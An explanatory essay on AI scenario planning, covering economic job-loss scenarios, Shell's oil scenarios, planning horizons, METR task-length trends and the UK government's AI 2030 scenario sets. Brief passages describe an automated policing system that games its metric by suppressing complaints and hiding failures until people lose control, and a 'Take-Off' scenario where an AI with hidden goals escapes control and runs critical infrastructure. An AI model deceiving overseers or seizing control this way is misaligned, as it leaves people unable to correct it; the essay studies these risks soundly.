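# Scenario planning for AI risks over the short, medium and long term, and why effects on society are hard to foresee

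## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict. Planners describe several ways events could go, work out what each would mean for them, and look for decisions that would work in more than one. The method grew out of American military research in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Economists, governments and AI companies now apply it to artificial intelligence, because people disagree about how AI will affect work, security and public life even over the next few years.

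A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could go, not a prediction that it will go that way. A forecast gives a probability or a range for a future event or quantity, and anyone can later score it against what happened.

### One question, answered both ways

Asked how many office jobs AI will displace by 2030, a forecaster gives a number. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, 15 forecasters answered a similar question, *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*. Their pooled estimate for 2030 was 9.75 percent, with a range from 4.28 to 19.9 percent. That is a small group, the question covers all workers and not only those in offices, and people may disagree about who counts as "replaced". But once 2030 is over, somebody can compare the estimate with the record.

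*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by the AI company Anthropic, uses a model of the US economy to build scenarios up to 2030. In the model, AI takes over some of the tasks in "cognitive" jobs, which include management, professional, sales and office work. Output rises, and firms need fewer people for those tasks. Where firms are slow to cut wages, the fall in demand leads to job losses. Unemployment then rises because people take time to find work in other occupations. Each scenario is a set of assumptions entered into the model: how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it adds to productivity, how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one, how many new tasks it creates for people, and how easily the labour market adjusts.

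They ran the model on three such sets, which they named modest, substantial and extreme. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper. Office employment falls by about 4 percent, and unemployment across the economy reaches 4.6 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work and creates almost no new knowledge tasks for them. Anthropic adds that this would probably require AI systems that improve themselves and firms that adopt them quickly. Brown (2026) reported in *How AI might reshape the economy* that office employment then drops by more than 20 percent and unemployment rises to nearly 12 percent, while the economy ends up about a third larger than it would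 be without AI.

Korinek and colleagues decline to say which of the two scenarios they expect. The scenarios, they write, are "not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". Each one is a long if-then statement, which is useful because it shows what a reader who accepts the "if" should expect.

The economists chose the two scenarios to match the spread of published predictions, and nobody has said how likely the truth is to fall between them, so they are not the ends of a confidence range. Cognitive workers make up about 62 percent of the American workforce, so the scenarios imply that job losses in these occupations would equal roughly 2.5 percent and more than 12 percent of all jobs. The Metaculus estimate falls between those figures, though the quantities are not quite the same, since many displaced workers in the model find other jobs. Press coverage can further blur the difference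 between a scenario and a forecast. Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, covers the same work but mentions only the extreme scenario in its headline.

A scenario also leaves things out by design, and the omissions can matter as much as the assumptions. The Anthropic model, for example, includes no recessions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported a finding by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. If that pattern holds, a recession before 2030 could bring job losses at times that none of the three scenarios includes.

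### Adding odds to a scenario

A person can give scenarios probabilities and combine them into a forecast. Suppose someone gives the substantial scenario an 80 percent chance and the extreme one 20 percent, ignoring the modest one for simplicity. The expected fall in office employment is the sum of each scenario's fall multiplied by its probability, or 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 percent. This is a sound forecast, but neither scenario has a fall of that size. A government that sized its retraining budget for 7.2 percent would have too much in the substantial scenario and far too little in the extreme one, which is one reason planners keep the scenarios separate.

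Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) combined scenarios with forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. Respondents first forecast the US economy without assuming any particular rate of AI progress. They then forecast it under three scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid, and estimated the probability of each. On average, economists gave a 61.4 percent chance that progress would be moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI.

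Economists' all-in forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts conditional on the rapid scenario varied widely. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon such AI would arrive. A single forecast can therefore hide large disagreements about what would happen if AI advanced fast.

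### Risk, deep uncertainty and kinds of future

Economists have long used "risk" narrowly, for situations where people know the odds. A motor insurer, for example, cannot predict which drivers will crash next year but can estimate fairly well how many will. In writing on AI, "risk" means a possible harm, whether or not anyone can quantify its probability. Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on how likely the outcomes are, or even on which outcomes are possible.

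The economics of AI comes close to that. Karger and colleagues cite a projection that AI will add 1.5 percent to US output by 2035. Another projection, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade in the countries most exposed to it, which compounds to about 4 to 14 percent. Economists also disagree about which outcomes belong on the list. Some of those who reviewed the Anthropic model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

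Those reviewers were arguing about a distinction that people who study the future make between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A possible future is anything that might happen. A plausible one could come about through causes people understand today. A probable one is likely given the evidence, and a preferred one is what somebody wants. Forecasters deal with probable futures. Scenario planners deal mostly with plausible ones, including some they think unlikely but too harmful to face unprepared. Preference is separate from the other three categories, since people can want an improbable future or dread a likely one. Preferences become relevant as soon as anyone acts on a scenario. Peter McCrory, one of the Anthropic economists, told Brown that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize".

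Scenarios about AI come in two main forms. A scenario set contains several contrasting scenarios, usually without probabilities, like the UK government's set for AI in 2030. A dated storyline describes one course of events in detail, with dates, as AI 2027 does.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

The word "scenario" came into planning through Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on nuclear strategy in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, and borrowed the word from film and theatre. No two nuclear powers had fought such a war, so he had no record from which to calculate odds. In 1961 he left to found the Hudson Institute, which sold RAND's methods to companies. The historian Thomas Turnbull writes that Kahn's approach there replaced statistics with metaphors and historical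 analogies. Shell was an early client, according to Turnbull's *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), and Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, went to California to meet Kahn in 1965.

At that time, Shell planned by forecast. Its planning system looked six years ahead and, Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios*, suited a familiar world of "more of the same". Longer-range studies suggested that this world was ending, because demand for oil was about to outgrow spare supply. Wack joined the planning group in London in 1971 and, with his colleague Ted Newland, tried to work out the consequences.

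Wack's main method was to separate what past events had already settled from what was still open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he explained, anyone can know that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days, because its cause has already happened. He called such developments predetermined elements. The oil market had several. Imports were growing faster each year, and only the Middle East could meet them. But no exporting country had both very large reserves and the capacity to spend very large revenues at home. Saudi Arabia could have pumped far more but would have gained little, because oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank. Wack's team concluded that producers would hold back supply and prices would rise sharply. The date, the size of the rise and the reactions of governments remained uncertain.

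They presented this to Shell's top management in September 1972. They placed the disruption in 1975, when producers and oil companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement, but the embargo came in October 1973.

That much took real foresight, but Shell's own planner, Wack, did not claim as much as the legend that Shell predicted the oil shock. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that one scenario anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. In Wack's account, a 1971 scenario had the tax collected by producing governments tripling, and he says of the 1973 scenarios that the planners did not know how high prices would go. Turnbull notes that other companies also warned governments of shortages, which were a natural fear as the producers' cartel, OPEC, grew stronger. Harvard Business Review (2013) is about right in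 saying that Shell's planners had envisioned the crises "to some extent".

It is harder to establish whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 set. He thought the 1973 scenarios worked much better, but he also says that the embargo convinced any managers who still doubted, which makes it difficult to separate the scenarios' effect from the embargo's. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they altered Shell's operating strategy at all. Turnbull, who worked through Wack's papers, agrees that much of Wack's reputation came later, from self-promotion and skilled publicity, but finds evidence in the papers that the scenario work did influence the company. Practitioners tend to defend a more modest claim. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World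 in Transition*, reviews fifty years of scenario work at Shell and elsewhere and values it for revealing opportunities and obstacles, while granting that no one can foresee the future with certainty.

Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell used scenarios strategically, to counter the claim that oil was a limited resource. That claim came from OPEC and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to economic growth. Shell's scenarios instead depicted an oil market full of innovation. If Andersson is right, the company presented a future it preferred as simply a possible one. Anthropic could be suspected of the same thing, since it sells the technology that its scenarios describe, although its extreme scenario does little to promote that technology.

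### Consequences nobody aimed at

Shell's planners mostly studied how the world would affect their company. Scenarios about AI also have to cover how a company's product affects the world, including its unintended and unanticipated consequences. An unintended consequence is one that nobody aimed at, whether or not anyone foresaw it. An unanticipated consequence is one that those responsible did not foresee. The second term goes back to the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which also explains why people fail to foresee the results of what they do. Later writers often use "unintended" instead, which obscures whether the effect was foreseen.

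A bank might install a chatbot to shorten its telephone queues, knowing that some clerks will lose their jobs. If the managers don't want this to happen, the job losses are unintended but anticipated. Customers might then start asking the chatbot whether to stop paying their rent, and some might follow bad advice. If nobody at the bank had thought of that, the harm is both unintended and unanticipated. A scenario written before the launch might have helped the managers imagine the bad advice. They didn't need one to foresee the job losses, which they already expected and only had to decide whether to accept.

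An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, so the harm to the bank's customers becomes an incident once someone reports it. An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as draft a contract or find a flaw in a program. People may not use a capability as soon as it exists. Karger and colleagues reminded their respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different kinds of task, so other firms can build it into products its developer never planned. This range of uses makes it harder to write scenarios for such a model than for an oil market.

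### What to ask of a scenario

Readers can judge a scenario by whether it is coherent, whether it matches later events and whether it helps people decide, but a scenario that passes one of these tests may fail the others. To test coherence, Wack's team at Shell wrote a scenario in which oil stayed plentiful, to show managers what they would have to believe to expect that outcome. The planners called it the "three miracles" scenario because it required large finds in every oil province at once, exporting countries willing to drain their reserves against their own interest, and a world with no wars or accidents to interrupt supply. Shell's explorers gave each province only a 30 percent chance of such a find. Readers have to wait to compare a scenario with events, and then decide how much a two-year error in timing should count against a scenario that got the cause right. Even a coherent scenario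 that turns out close to the truth can leave two thirds of the people who heard it doing what they would have done anyway.

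## What changes between a short, a medium and a long horizon?

A scenario's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks, and it determines how long readers must wait to compare the scenario with events. Writers on AI often recognise only two horizons, calling an issue "near-term" if society already faces it, as with biased algorithms or self-driving car accidents, and "long-term" if it would come from much more advanced AI. But as Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), these labels mix up four separate things.

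AI issues differ along four dimensions, all of them matters of degree. Capabilities refers to whether an issue comes from current AI systems or far more advanced ones. Impacts refers to whether the effects on society come immediately or much later. Certainty is how well people understand the issue, and extremity is how large the harm could be. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote one guide that defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. An effect of today's systems that lasts fifty years does not clearly fit either category.

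Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such effects for this reason. For example, unfair decisions by current algorithms could create irreversible inequalities, and applications that need a lot of personal data could change what people expect of privacy.

Dependence on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, could be another case. A person who relies on a companion today could still rely on it in ten years, even if AI doesn't improve. The harm could also affect one lonely user or a whole generation, so it has short-, medium- and long-term versions.

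### Months: incidents and forecasts

Over the next few months, most of what matters is already under way. Planners can use incident reports, complaints and usage figures, and forecasters can start from last year's numbers. A useful question might be how many incidents involving AI companions a database will record by next June. Forecasters can score their answers within the year and learn from their mistakes while they still remember their reasoning.

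However, incident data capture sudden harms better than gradual ones. A government that relied on incident reports would probably notice an AI companion leaking private conversations, but miss users becoming dependent on their companions and seeing friends a little less each month. To detect that, it would also need regular surveys of how much people use companions and whom else they talk to.

### Years: scenario sets

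Prunkl and Whittlestone describe the medium term as roughly the next five to ten years, and argue that studying it helps people both prevent coming harms and prepare for later ones. They discuss earlier work by Seth Baum, who looked for ways to reconcile "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, with "futurists", who want it on radically more powerful AI. They also discuss Edward Parson and colleagues, who chose to work on intermediate impacts and horizons because their expertise applied best there and other researchers were paying less attention to them. The medium term is relevant to both of Baum's camps because present trends still limit what can happen, but laws and institutions have time to change before much more advanced systems arrive.

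They can change in several directions, though, so a set of scenarios suits this horizon better than a single forecast. For AI companions, one critical uncertainty is whether people use them to supplement friendships or replace them. Another is whether their makers earn more when users stay longer. Combining the two gives four scenarios, and a planner can ask whether a proposed rule, such as an age limit, would help in all of them.

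A Stanford project shows what a single outlook can miss. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the One Hundred Year Study on AI, which plans to bring together a new panel about every five years for at least a century. Its first report, in 2016, looked ahead to 2030 in eight areas of city life. The panel sensibly distinguished tasks from whole jobs and expected AI to replace tasks sooner. But it also wrote that each application takes years of specialised research, and in 2018 Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI "science fiction". General-purpose models have since made both statements out of date. The panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, which is reasonable when writing one balanced account. A set of scenarios, however, could have included general-purpose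 AI even if no one thought it likely.

### Decades: reasoning back from an end state

In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) look much further ahead, to effects that people would still feel about a century after the decision to develop or use an AI system. They identify five areas where AI could have such effects: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, the ways societies produce and judge information, and the values that steer humanity's future.

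Much of Clarke and Whittlestone's concern is about lock-in, where some important feature of the world becomes fixed for an extremely long time. Competition has often prevented this. Japan's rulers largely did without firearms for over 200 years, under a social order dominated by samurai, but had to take them up again when Western powers threatened to colonise the country. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI could make a regime harder to dislodge. Rulers could use it to find and suppress opponents, or build their aims into AI systems that, unlike human successors, would reliably keep pursuing them.

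Planners have no record from which to forecast such things, but they can choose an end state and work backwards to what would have to happen first. Safety engineers trace the causes of accidents in a similar way, using techniques like those Koessler and Schuett have reviewed for AI companies.

Clarke and Whittlestone tell a story, based on work by Paul Christiano, that shows how this could go. Designers train an automated policing system to reduce *reported* crime, which it can do by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures as well as by preventing crime. The system seems to be succeeding, so officials stop training people for police work and lose the ability to take control back. Eventually, AI systems with the wrong objectives have more influence over the future than people do. Laying out these steps helps people see where to intervene. For example, a government could survey victims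 directly or keep enough trained officers to run the service without AI.

For companions, the end state might be a society where most people get their picture of the world from a companion, and a handful of firms control them all. To reach it, companions would have to become very persuasive, users would have to trust them above other sources, and governments would have to let a few firms dominate the market. Reasoning backwards from the end state can identify these conditions, but not how likely they are. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss persuasion tools that adapt their message to each user, but they also describe rival tools splitting society into groups that hardly talk to each other. Some effects may make no lasting difference. Clarke and Whittlestone note that if Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else probably would have soon afterwards. Similarly, a generation that grows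 up with companions might tire of them.

### Why five years is no longer five years

Horizons of the same number of years can bring different amounts of change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their task length, which it calls "time horizon": the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has each AI system try the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's success to the human time. The task length is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

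An AI's task length is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. A task length of two hours does not mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a task length of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

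When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the task-length measure with colleagues at METR, leading models scored about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. UK government scenarios to 2040 cite METR figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, so the figure doubled about every three months.

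METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

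Even specialists have found this pace hard to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one in five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that these forecasts already felt "much too conservative". If a working week means 40 hours, the November result is close to the top of Cotra's January range.

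The growth rate is more certain than the lengths themselves. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure, which is for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth from 4 minutes to the ends of that interval implies doubling times of 3.6 and 2.3 months, a much narrower spread. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times and reached a similar conclusion. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are quite possible for long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of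 tasks, and the November update added longer tasks.

The choice of starting point also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The UK comparison starts at 4 minutes, so nearly three of its seven and a half doublings fall below 30 minutes, where progress is easier. The 3.6-month figure is a better guide to the present pace.

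It is much less clear how far the trend applies outside such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models on the results. METR's update included tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

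*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a general index of AI capability to estimate that the best models in September had a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. That is 133 times what OpenAI found in its own internal work, which implies about 12 minutes. The comparison is between an estimate for tidy test problems and results from messy real projects, so it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a task length of "a week" can do a week of someone's job. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

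The faster pace shortens some planning horizons but not others. At the rate METR first published, five years would bring eight or nine doublings. At 3.6 months each, the same number takes about two years and seven months. The Stanford study's organisers expected to have several years to shape the project, but within months they had to compress the schedule because AI was entering daily life so quickly. Laws and habits don't change faster just because software does. An AI companion may become far more capable in two years, but the effects of growing up with one will still take a childhood to appear. Planners can give the capability and the impact in a scenario separate dates, and revise the scenario when AI reaches a stated capability, whatever the year.

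### How a small yearly risk adds up

A small annual risk also becomes more serious over a long horizon. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is 0.99ⁿ. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 percent over 5 years and 63 percent over 100.

This assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. But better safeguards could lower the risk over time, and more capable systems could raise it. The years also stop being independent if people are unsure what the yearly risk is. Suppose they think it equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but every safe year is some evidence that the true figure is zero. The table compares the cases.

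| Yearly risk | Over 5 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 percent | 4.9 percent | 63 percent |
| Starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years | 4.3 percent | 14 percent |
| Equal chance of being 0 or 2 percent throughout | 4.8 percent | 43 percent |

The assumptions hardly matter over five years, but they change the answer more than fourfold over a century. Anyone who quotes the 63 percent figure should therefore also defend the assumption that nobody will learn to reduce the risk. The table also shows why steadily reducing a risk can be worth more than holding it at a level that looks low in any one year.

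### Do long-term scenarios distract from present harms?

Sums like these help explain why some people put distant catastrophes first. If an outcome is bad enough, even a small chance of it can seem to outweigh harms happening now. Critics object that this draws attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote Kate Crawford, who complained in 2016 that such worries are "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". They also quote Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

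Crawford and Ng are making different objections. Ng argues that nobody can do useful work on such a distant problem. That objection has become much weaker now that general-purpose models exist and people can test them for dangerous behaviour. Crawford's objection does not depend on how advanced AI is. Regulators have limited time and funders have limited money, and people can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh a real but smaller harm. A sceptic could add that the figures behind the comparison are often guesses, while algorithms have already wrongly refused benefits to real people.

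Defenders of long-term work reply that the size of a harm should count. They also argue that the two kinds of harm are less separate than the critics suggest. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) points out that harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe, and that one general-purpose model could fail in many important uses at once. Catastrophes also tend to hurt disadvantaged people most, so people who care about fairness have a reason to prevent them.

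Some of the disagreement comes from misunderstanding. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute as actually being about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

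Clearing up such confusions still leaves a disagreement about values. Some people think we owe more to those alive today, or to those who are worst off, and better forecasts will not change their minds. The conflict is fairly mild for dependence on AI companions, because research on why people become dependent now would help with every horizon. But a foundation with money for only one project would still have to choose between a helpline for today's users and a study of what companions might do to public debate by 2100.

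## How is a set of alternative AI futures built?

Inventing several AI futures is easier than choosing several that differ in useful ways and each make sense on their own. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains five, which the office built quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. The office published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

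### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

More than 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed through workshops and reviews. The team began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves, whether computing power would run short and how the public would feel about AI. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Every scenario included developments that seemed more certain, such as the most advanced models improving for a few more years and a few companies staying at or near the front. Wack had sorted facts about the oil market in much the same way at Shell.

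For each critical uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI responds when a person calls on it and cannot improve itself. At the high end, it acts without human input, even in the physical world, and can set its own goals. The office admits that such either-or choices are unrealistic, but they reduce the possible futures to a countable number, since five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

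The team then checked every outcome against every other and dropped combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help pick a final five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". After this, the team restored the detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor and describing how the world reached it.

So the vote doesn't show which futures the experts thought likely. The team also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action and the scenarios included no action by the UK government. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation, so a minister could not use them to ask what Britain should do if countries began to work together closely on AI.

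### Judging pairs instead of whole futures

The team cut 32 combinations to 13 using morphological analysis. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, traces the method to the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky, who wanted to map every possible form of a problem that cannot be quantified. A planner lists the factors and the values each could take, and a complete future combines one value from every factor. The planner then checks each pair of values and discards any future containing two that could not hold in the same world. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, notes that this step also tests whether the concepts are clear, because people who cannot say whether two values clash have often defined one of them vaguely.

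With *n* factors of *k* values each, there are kⁿ possible futures. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of factors, each with k² pairs of values, so the planner must judge n(n − 1)/2 × k² pairs of values. The first UK set had five factors of two values each, which gives 40 pairs and only 32 futures, so the method saved no work. It still helped because people find a two-part question easier to answer and argue about than a five-part one. The method does save work on larger problems. Six factors on five-point scales, as in the 2026 revision, allow 5⁶ = 15,625 futures but only 15 × 25 = 375 pairs. At a minute each, judging the futures would take about 260 hours and judging the pairs a little over six.

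The drawback is that each judgement can have a large effect. If a team decides that high capability cannot go with low use, it rules out every future that combines the two. The other three of the five factors can still take either value, so the decision removes 2³ = 8 of the 32 futures. Four such decisions can reduce the 32 futures to 13, if each shares an outcome with the next. If one of them is wrong, up to eight possible futures are removed before anyone votes, and the experts who vote have no reason to notice.

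Planners can safely exclude a pair of conditions that contradict each other, such as one company owning every leading model while many companies compete at the front. Excluding a pair is less safe when it conflicts only with what people currently believe about the world. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018) uses both kinds of exclusion for Norwegian defence planning. It describes threats by their actor, goal, method and means, tries to list every value each could take, and arrives at six classes of scenario, from strategic attack to crime. Listing every value is much harder for AI. Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) also allows normative exclusions, which rule out combinations that planners judge undesirable or out of bounds, but only if planners make them carefully and label them clearly.

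### What changed in June 2026

The Government Office for Science revised its set of scenarios because AI had become far more capable, investment and use had grown, and relations between the major powers had shifted. According to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the five critical uncertainties had held up well, but reviewers suggested some changes. The main one was to separate labour displacement from adoption, so that the scenarios no longer combined how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. The office also moved constraints such as computing power into the capability factor, renamed safety "security", and rewrote all the evidence.

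Each of the six factors now has a five-point scale with a description of both ends. The scales are relative to today, so a capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. The office says it used the same methodology as before, but it doesn't describe a second shortlist or vote. Four of the new scenarios are reworked versions of old ones.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
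|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good news: 5 for security means that AI systems do what their operators intend, but 5 for displacement means that they replace large numbers of workers. (Slow Burn's distribution score is 3 in its narrative, used here, and 2 in an annex.)

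In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, organisations limit what they let AI do, and job losses stay within a few sectors. It replaces a scenario called AI Disappoints, because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if the models improved slowly, firms would keep finding new uses for them. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, which benefits both small firms and criminals. Its predecessor, AI "Wild West", had a capability score of 3, which the office cut to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown.

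In the next two scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and the economy booms. The office added this new scenario to balance risks with opportunities. In Transformation Economy, firms replace their staff with AI. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes abroad. The office raised this scenario's adoption score from 3 in the 2023 version to 5, reasoning that AI can hardly cause mass unemployment unless a great many firms use it.

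Take-Off combines two older scenarios. In it, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and the leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure.

Pairing scenarios by capability was a good decision. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy start from the same technology, so a reader can see that the difference for workers comes from how firms use it and who owns it. The same is true of Slow Burn and Open Frontier, while Take-Off is the only unpaired scenario.

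### Capable AI that few people use

The Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that higher capability brings higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and are trusted more. Accordingly, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The 2023 set had an exception, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. The office merged this scenario with another to form Take-Off, which removed the combination of high capability and low use.

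The office lists this assumption as a limitation. It accepts that AI could become very capable without spreading far if access were restricted or if laws, habits and organisations hindered adoption. It did not formally rule out such futures, but none of the scenarios in the set represents them. On five-point scales, each pair of capability and adoption scores occurs in 5⁴ = 625 futures. Four pairs combine a capability score of 4 or 5 with an adoption score of 1 or 2, so there are 2,500 such futures, or 16 percent of the total.

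These futures are plausible. According to the office's own evidence, only about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms used it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that technical breakthroughs could coincide with slow adoption and falling public acceptance. A government in that world would have unusual problems. Criminals might use the best AI available to attack hospitals that still ran on old software. A treasury that had counted on AI to raise productivity would be short of money.

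Competition between firms is a reasonable argument for the assumption. In its high-adoption scenarios, the office supposes that AI becomes much cheaper than a human worker, so firms that use it take business from those that don't. If so, low adoption would eventually end, but it could easily last until 2030, which is as far as the main narratives go.

Merging two scenarios into Take-Off removed two other combinations of scores from the set. Unpredictable Advanced AI had scored 5 for both capability and access, and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge had scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In the only remaining scenario with very advanced AI, the US government and its leading companies control access and the best system has escaped human control. A reader could conclude that fast progress always ends that way. The office argues that safety work tends to lag behind capability, but it also reports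 that downloadable models match private ones after about three months, which makes a future of very capable and widely available AI look quite plausible.

Any short set has gaps like these. Each scenario has six scores, which make 15 pairs, so five scenarios can show at most 75 of the 375 possible pairs. These five show exactly 75. The other 300 include impossible combinations, unlikely ones and some that the writers had no room for.

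### What the office left out on purpose

The office gives no probabilities and says estimating them was outside the project's scope. Readers therefore cannot tell how likely the office thinks Slow Burn is compared with Take-Off.

It also leaves out any policy response by the UK government, so that officials can add their own and see what difference it makes (a later section covers this stress test). This makes the scenarios worse than the Government Office for Science expected, since its first report called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. The rule is also hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have agreed international safety standards. The UK belongs to that alliance, so it must have had some policy.

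Finally, none of the six factors is about effects on society. The narratives mention such effects, mostly under adoption, and the office suggests that policymakers work out the consequences for loneliness, inequality, education and job quality themselves. The omission matters for questions such as dependence on AI companions. Many young people depend on companions for friendship or romance in Slow Burn, where AI is least capable, and many prefer them to human friends in Take-Off, where it is most capable. This suggests that capability doesn't determine dependence. But because dependence has no scale of its own, no two scenarios differ only in that respect, and an official drafting rules for companions would have to write such a pair.

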